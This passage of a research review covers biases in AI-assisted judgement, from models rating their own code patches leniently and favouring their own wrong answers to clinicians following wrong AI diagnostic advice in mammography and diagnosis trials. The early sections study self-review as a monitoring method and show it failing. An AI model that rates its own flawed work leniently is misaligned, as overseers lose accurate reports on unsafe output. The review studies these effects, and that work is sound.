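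These figures describe one model's code on one task, and an AUC of 0.99 may be unusually good. A reader commenting on the researchers' summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong noticed that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's code lower than code from GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model. The tasks may have been easy enough for both, or the ratings may have been poor. It would be risky to assume that a fresh context makes a model a nearly perfect reviewer.

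### Position, authorship and reasoning

In a fresh context, telling a model that it had written insecure patches had little effect on how it rated them. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patches to that model, to another model or to nobody. Satla and Nagaraj also found that authorship labels barely change a model's ratings. Placing a patch in the model's own turn changed ratings much more.

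A likely reason is that a line in the user's message only makes a claim about who wrote the patch, whereas a patch in the model's turn is part of what the model has already done in the conversation, so calling it dangerous would be inconsistent with its earlier action. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave like coherent agents contributes to the bias, but they did not test this.

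Position accounted for only part of the bias. In the code tasks, the bias was strong when a model had written the patch itself, and often weak or absent when the researchers put another model's patch in its turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own work in some way. The same result counts against a LessWrong reader's suggestion that ratings might rise because the context contains the same text twice, since repetition should also raise the ratings of another model's patch.

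Other results suggest that position alone can bias models' judgments. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, position raised models' confidence even in exam answers they would not have chosen. In Khullar and colleagues' simulated computer tasks, some models gave lower risk ratings to actions in their own turn even though the researchers had supplied those actions. Authorship may have mattered less in these experiments because short answers and routine actions contain few signs of who produced them.

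Models can also judge their own work more harshly. Ten models rated the harmfulness of the same essays in different settings, and seven gave harsher ratings on average when the essays appeared as their own. Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harmful, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful. The paper's main text describes leniency as more common in this task, which could be true of individual ratings but not of the models' averages.

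Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of code. Longer reasoning weakened the model's bias toward rating its own work leniently in some cases, but not consistently. The context already presents the work as the model's own when the reasoning starts, so the model can produce better arguments for a lenient rating as easily as it can find the fault. This experiment covered only one model.

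These results also mean that a realistic test of a reviewer, before it is put to use, has to include work that the model has just produced. A fixed set of examples with known outcomes can hide the effect of the format. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, its AUC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that the format was harmless, and might set an approval threshold that lets through too much bad work once the model reviews its own patches.

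Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations. They did not examine long conversations or ones where a summary has replaced the original exchange, so the size of the bias after a day of consultation about a real patient is unknown.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, unlike self-attribution bias, arises when a model compares its own work with another author's. If the physician pastes the model's plan and a colleague's plan into a fresh context without naming either author, the plan's position in the conversation can no longer make the model lenient. But the model may still favour its own plan, because it prefers the style or relies on the same reasoning that produced the plan.

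Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) brought this tendency to wide attention. It found that models comparing summaries tended to prefer their own and could often recognise them. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries strengthened or weakened accordingly. For some models, swapping the labels naming each summary's source reversed the preference. Labels can therefore matter when a model chooses between two texts, even though they had little effect when the models Khullar and colleagues tested rated a single text.

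A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate this justified preference from bias. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly when those answers were right. Harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own wrong answer, appeared mainly on questions the model had trouble solving.

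Even that can be a sign of confusion instead of favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may not be able to tell which of two solutions is correct, and if it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by giving the judging model a second comparison, in which another model's wrong answer took the place of its own:

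excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

For each problem in a mathematics set, the models compared the same better answer with their own wrong answer and with other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20.0 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6%, 5.1 points less than it gave the others. Qwen therefore favoured its own answers, while Llama was just a poor judge of those problems.

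Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction, though some of the larger Qwen and Llama models still showed a clear bias. On news summaries, the type of task used in the 2024 work, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than those of other models. That last result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summary was better, and it covers only 59 cases for one of the two sets of articles.

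The evidence on reasoning is mixed here too. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. After applying the correction, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models.

The correction does not undermine the results on self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared the same model's ratings of the same text. Differences in quality or in the model's ability therefore cannot explain the change in ratings.

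### Earlier scores in the file

An earlier assessment can affect a new one even if the model sees only a score or label from it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more meaning acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. Each model rated each text three times, once with no history, once with a note that the text was a revision, and once with a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text.

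Of the 192,000 evaluations attempted in the experiment, 185,271 produced a valid score. The table compares the full-note condition with the no-history condition. Cohen's d expresses the change in score as a multiple of the scores' typical spread.

| Model | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
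| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

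The decrease was statistically significant in seven of the eight models, although in Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to matter. The effect on decisions depends on how close a model's scores are to the pass mark. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest standardised effect, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 22. Scores for code reviews fell by an average of only 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other types of text. The many repetitions make the averages for these 20 texts precise, but 20 texts are a small sample of what a model might review.

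GPT-4.1 showed ordinary anchoring on one summary, where its rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. But on one piece of creative writing, it lowered its rating by nearly the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It seems to have responded to being told that the text had already failed. Some reduction would have been reasonable if the earlier score had been genuine, and nothing in the prompt revealed that it was random. The experiment still shows that the earlier score affected the later rating.

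Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks whether business messages comply with rules, using human labels as the correct answers. An earlier model had classified 222 of these cases wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when shown no earlier label and 11.3% when shown the wrong one. On another 219 cases, a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. In ordinary use, some earlier labels would be right and could help, so these figures measure the harm from wrong labels, not the overall effect of showing labels.

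A warning to disregard the earlier assessment worked in one test but not in another. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not the false label was present. But on the summary, the note lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

A line such as "clot risk: low" in the invented patient's notes could therefore bias a new assessment, even in a fresh context. The line might come from the model's first answer, but nothing in the notes would show that.

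### Continuing a failing plan

Suppose the patient has taken antibiotics for two days and is no better, and the physician has to decide whether to continue them. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of an earlier decision to take it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 by having people play a company executive and invest in one of two divisions. When they later had more money to divide, they were most likely to favour a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

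Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials of this exercise and variations on it with OpenAI's o4-mini. Acting alone, the model cut funding to the division it had chosen if that division did badly, giving it an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million. When a predecessor had made the choice, the failing division received $5.18 million. Successful divisions received about $14 million in both cases. The model therefore gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the original decision itself, the opposite of the effect in people.

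This is good evidence that o4-mini does not automatically escalate, but the model may have recognised the experiment and reproduced the textbook answer. The experiment is famous, and the prompts kept the dates 1967 and 1972 for the two investments.

In another 2,000 trials, the model advised an executive who proposed a plan for the new money. It never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division. According to the paper, however, it supported moving money out of a failing division in only 12.6% of cases, and out of a successful one in 85.8%. A sensible adviser would support moving money out of the failing division more often, so either the advice was strange or the scoring did not measure what the researchers intended.

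Barkett and colleagues then had pairs of models discuss the second investment after a bad result. Pairs of equals who had to decide jointly escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) for pairs with one decision-maker and one assistant. If this result is sound, asking two models to reach a consensus could make a failing plan harder to abandon.

The paper's report of this experiment has serious gaps. It does not define what counted as escalation in the discussions. It gives the average share of the money going to one division as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal ones, but 0.487 for all pairs together. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. No model working alone was scored in the same way, so the trials cannot show how much of the escalation came from discussion. The difference between the two kinds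 of pair is large enough to justify repeating the experiment, but it is not yet a reliable guide for organising a planning staff.

In the final 2,000 trials, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The character's stock options depended on that division, their job was insecure, and they faced a divorce and a child's university fees. The model allocated an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget to the division.

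No trial used the same figures without the personal story, so it is hard to know what to compare this result with. Barkett and colleagues used an even split as the neutral point, but a neutral adviser might have recommended much less or more than half. The trials also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The median allocation and the lower quartile were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so about half of the trials or more must have produced one of two answers to a single prompt.

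The role the model played is a bigger problem. The character had financial reasons to protect the division, and the model was prompted to consider the character's legacy, so a convincing portrayal would favour the division. The result shows that o4-mini can play an executive who escalates, but not that it would escalate when advising one.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gives an example of how a role can create an apparent bias. In a classic conformity experiment, several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described an ordinary task, but it went along in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. In some of those replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer.

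Bose also tested whether the same model would continue a failing project because of money already spent. Mentioning the earlier investment changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 percentage points in all 12 conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. Naming the experiment made no difference. Bose cites a separate study of eight models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

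Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so the right choice was fairly obvious. Real failures are rarely so clear. A patient who hasn't improved after two days might have a clot, or might need another day of the antibiotic. None of these experiments tests whether a model persists too long when the evidence is ambiguous, though an earlier recommendation could do the most harm in such cases.

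The evidence so far doesn't support a general claim that models escalate, but it suggests care with prompts that give the model a personal stake. A planner who writes "you are the officer who designed this operation" may get the answer such an officer would give.

### When a case arrives over several messages

In real consultations, information often arrives in stages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects accuracy. The researchers split 600 tasks, including programming, database queries, school mathematics and summaries, into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For example, a problem about how long it takes to make 60 snowballs became one message with the question and further messages with the production rate, the target and the melting rate.

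Fifteen models scored about 90% on average when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces over several messages. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording did not cause the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages lowered performance.

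Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and format to separate ability from consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When models received tasks in pieces, ability fell by 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but success on a given attempt depended much more on chance.

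One cause was that models gave complete answers before they had enough information. They filled the gaps with guesses, then relied too heavily on those answers even after receiving the missing facts. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much accuracy as the others.

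Repeating the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the whole task at once and 59.1% when it received the task in pieces. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6%. That message contained all the necessary facts, so most of the remaining loss presumably came from the earlier conversation, which was still in the context.

That earlier conversation includes both the user's messages and the model's own replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried to isolate the effect of the replies, using much the same tasks and some newer models. When tasks arrived in pieces, average scores on a 0-to-1 scale fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and between 0.193 and 0.224 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The researchers then took 2,973 of these conversations, replaced each of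 the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

This raised the average score by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss, because large gains on some tasks were mostly offset by large losses on others. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 when the model had to issue software commands and fell by 0.133 when it had to write code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful parts of the program. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies.

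Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of this is luck, because the researchers had selected failures and tried several replacements in each, and rerunning a conversation without edits can also turn a failure into a success. To allow for that, they compared edited and unedited reruns of 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. The edit still helped, but by only 0.085 on average. They found no simple rule for identifying the harmful reply, which was not consistently among the most recent.

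The replay removed the model's replies but kept the user's messages unchanged. Some of those messages would have made less sense without the replies, and a real physician would have written something different, which limits how well the result applies to real consultations. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a model's earlier answers as the main cause of every failure in a long conversation, and against routinely deleting all of them.

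Misunderstanding is another possible cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that Laban and colleagues' simulated users did not correct the model's wrong assumptions. It attributes most of the loss to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance. The two explanations are compatible, since a vague first message can lead the model to a wrong guess that then influences its later replies.

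Other work from 2026 finds similar losses in different settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting a model look up documents improved its answers but did not remove the loss. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy fell by up to about 30% of its original level when users changed their requests along the way. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six older models through eight rounds of changes to a program. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some function that had worked before, and later rounds rarely restored it. A model revising a treatment plan could similarly drop a precaution that the old version included.

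The medical evidence is less consistent. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so the conversation may not have caused the whole fall.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) presented possible answers to medical questions either all at once or over several turns. Spreading them over several turns lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 16.8 for GPT-4o, but only 2.3 for GPT-5.2. The larger models were fairly good at keeping a correct answer, but had more trouble continuing to withhold an answer when the simulated user kept suggesting wrong ones. A physician who proposes one diagnosis after another may therefore get the model to accept one, even if a diagnosis can't be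 made without a scan.

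## How a model's recommendation changes the expert's judgement

A biased recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it. The physician in the invented case has examined the patient and can overrule the model. To test how well that protects patients, researchers have deliberately given experts wrong advice. Many experts followed it, including some with more than 15 years of practice, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the form of the advice.

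### Why advice is hard to set aside

A physician who reads "pneumonia, heart failure, pulmonary embolism" has three diagnoses to compare and less reason to think of a fourth. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) relates this to research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of a problem's possible causes. That research suggests that a longer list creates a stronger illusion of completeness, so people are less likely to think of what it omits.

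Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if the doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Bad advice probably also does the most damage at that early stage, so asking experts to answer before they see the advice could reduce its benefit as well as its harm.

Models also give reasons in confident, well-organised prose whether or not they are right. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent wording makes doctors trust a model too much, but found no study that tested this directly. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes a study that came close. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used a dermatology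 tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The article warns that polished explanations can make users feel more expert than they are, and reports that this effect was much weaker, though still present, in users with clinical training.

Doctors may respond to advice from a colleague much as they do to advice from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

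### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

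| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That group had only five people, so its figures are imprecise.

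The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so these differences combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, a third of their 60-point difference would come from the benefit of right suggestions. Sánchez adds that the simulated system made mistakes far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists can be very susceptible to wrong suggestions, but we can't use it to predict how many errors a real system would cause.

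*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested a real language model. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references whenever they chose. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

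Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

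These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But this trial also had no group working without AI, so it measures the gap between good and bad advice. The harm from bad advice compared with no advice may have been smaller. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group either, so the course may have helped even though it did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

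*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial that used the same basic design to test a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

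This is encouraging, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. ChatGPT had not made those errors itself, and the other models may not have been prone to them either. An error that ChatGPT makes on its own could reflect a gap that all the models share, and the traffic light might then be green despite the error.

### Missing what the system did not flag

An omission is harder to notice because there is no wrong suggestion to question. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas of an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in July 2026. Ten screening readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The researchers analysed 60 cases and deliberately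 included many that the tool got wrong.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is stronger evidence of harm than the comparison in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, because it measures the same readers with and without AI.

Eye-tracking cameras also recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These reductions of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain the loss of sensitivity on their own. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

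The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on their own, but only two did so when they could see the tool's marks. Those marks carried suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. In this study, AI increased errors of omission but not errors of commission, so a test that measured only whether readers followed false alarms would not have detected the added omissions.

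Experts using AI can miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) used 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. After discussing the cases, radiologists found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had missed, but false alarms fell from 124 to 53. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is among the women screened, and cancer is far less common in ordinary screening than in this sample.

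Readers can also miss a cancer that the software has found. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), AI acted as the first reader and a person as the second. Of the 45 cancers that the second readers missed, the AI had missed 32 and marked 13. The 13 are errors of underreliance, as when clinicians in Kenya ignored valid alerts. Some of the other 32 were probably hard to see, so the AI probably didn't cause all of those misses.

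Real screening programmes can still benefit from AI, even if it causes radiologists to miss some cancers. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, when missed cancers often surface, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 versus 1.76).

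None of these screening systems is a language model. A language model can leave a diagnosis off a written list much as screening software can fail to mark a tumour, but a reader of the list cannot tell whether the model assessed the missing diagnosis. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller than in mammography when a physician's model fails to suggest a scan.

### Time pressure and experience

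Checking advice takes time, so experts might rely on it more when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did the task unaided and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from an image-analysis AI. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

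A common measure in research of this kind is the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight an expert gives to advice is the change in their estimate divided by the gap between their initial estimate and the advice. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that 0.5 is generally reasonable if the advice is well intended and independent of the expert's own estimate. People give advice a weight of only about 0.3 on average, although general practitioners in one study gave an AI's cancer-risk estimates a weight of about 0.54.

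Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model to estimate how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final one. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's. Its influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more.

The researchers call this influence anchoring, but some of it was probably justified, because the AI improved the experts' performance overall. In about 7% of consultations, an expert whose unaided estimate had been correct gave a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice, which is clearer evidence of bias. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency, since experts can give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart. A second unaided round would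 have shown how often that happens.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI, consistent with the mammography results. So did experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Feeling surer after consulting a model is therefore not a sign that a physician has checked its advice.

Time pressure may not have the same effect in other tasks. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and another in which they relied on it less. Bad advice also misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so it can mislead experts even without severe time pressure.

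### Which explanations help

If experts can see a model's reasons, they may be better able to tell when it is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with real answers from GPT-4, including its mistakes. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to work without AI or with answers in one of three formats:

- A single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- A differential diagnosis, which here meant a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.
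- A step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Each radiologist typed in a diagnosis for 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a brief description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the model's leading diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
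|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. With a ranked list, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if it wasn't.

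Step-by-step explanations produced the best results, and lists of possible diagnoses produced the most errors of commission. The result for lists is surprising because doctors use differential diagnosis to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses limits doctors to considering those five, whereas a single line of reasoning leaves them free to consider others once they spot a flaw in it.

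However, part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning arose because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned that way, so those radiologists received better advice. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with a list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 77.6% without AI. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But the restriction removed many informative cases, and an analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

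The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only a few cases. The model was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave a list (judged by its first entry). These were not all the same cases, so radiologists may have followed the lists more often partly because the mistakes in them were more believable.

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether a model's diagnosis is correct, but one of their results fits this poorly. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning agreed with the diagnosis in 91% of cases if the reasoning was also right and in 94% if the reasoning was wrong. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the reasoning, but then they were not using it to check the answer.

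The radiologists also rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a hospital probably could not have found the format that worked best by asking its doctors which one they liked.

### What the PreA trial could have detected

PreA, a chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI model, interviews patients before they see a specialist. It suggests one to three diagnoses and gives the evidence for and against each, partly to reduce anchoring. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested it with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff or not use it.

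Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report before the consultation. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used PreA alone, averaging 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, and those patients also found communication easier. To test whether the reports had biased the specialists, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell notes about patients who had used PreA from notes about those who had not, but it could not distinguish them. They regard this as compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

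The classifier's score was an F1 of 0.57. F1 combines precision, the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really were PreA notes, with recall, the share of all PreA notes that the classifier found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier did no better than chance. Of the 876 notes in the analysis, 576 (66%) concerned patients who had used PreA. If the test notes had the same mix, tossing a coin would give a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.57.

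This is good evidence against a large change in how specialists wrote their notes. If they had copied whole reports, the classifier would probably have detected the style. But the trial made copying difficult by showing the reports only on the patient's phone.

A change in diagnosis would be much harder to detect. Suppose PreA had led specialists to a different diagnosis in one patient out of 20. The researchers used a third of the notes for testing, so about 10 of the roughly 190 PreA notes in the test set would differ. A note that wrongly diagnoses pneumonia reads much like one that correctly diagnoses it, so the classifier would have little to distinguish them by. Tao and colleagues also found no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments, but diagnosing pneumonia instead of a clot wouldn't change the number of diagnoses.

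PreA's reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. They disagreed in only a few per cent, and in the rest the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it matched PreA's more than nine times out of ten. This could mean that PreA was usually right, that specialists adopted its suggestions, or both. Tao and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no PreA reports for control patients to compare with the specialists' notes. Cusacovich and colleagues did have this comparison for their copilot in Madrid.

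PreA's suggestions probably did influence the specialists somewhat. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for making decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valued features. Such influence can benefit patients. The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, so its results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice misled physicians. It shows that a chatbot can save time without visibly changing specialists' notes, but not that specialists would catch its mistakes.

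### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians might still correct a bad system over time by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 self-identified doctors. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. Labels presented as an AI's output described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, though no language model or working AI was involved. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

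The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Drug worked: "high sensitivity" | Drug worked: "low sensitivity" | Drug useless: "high sensitivity" | Drug useless: "low sensitivity" |
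|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

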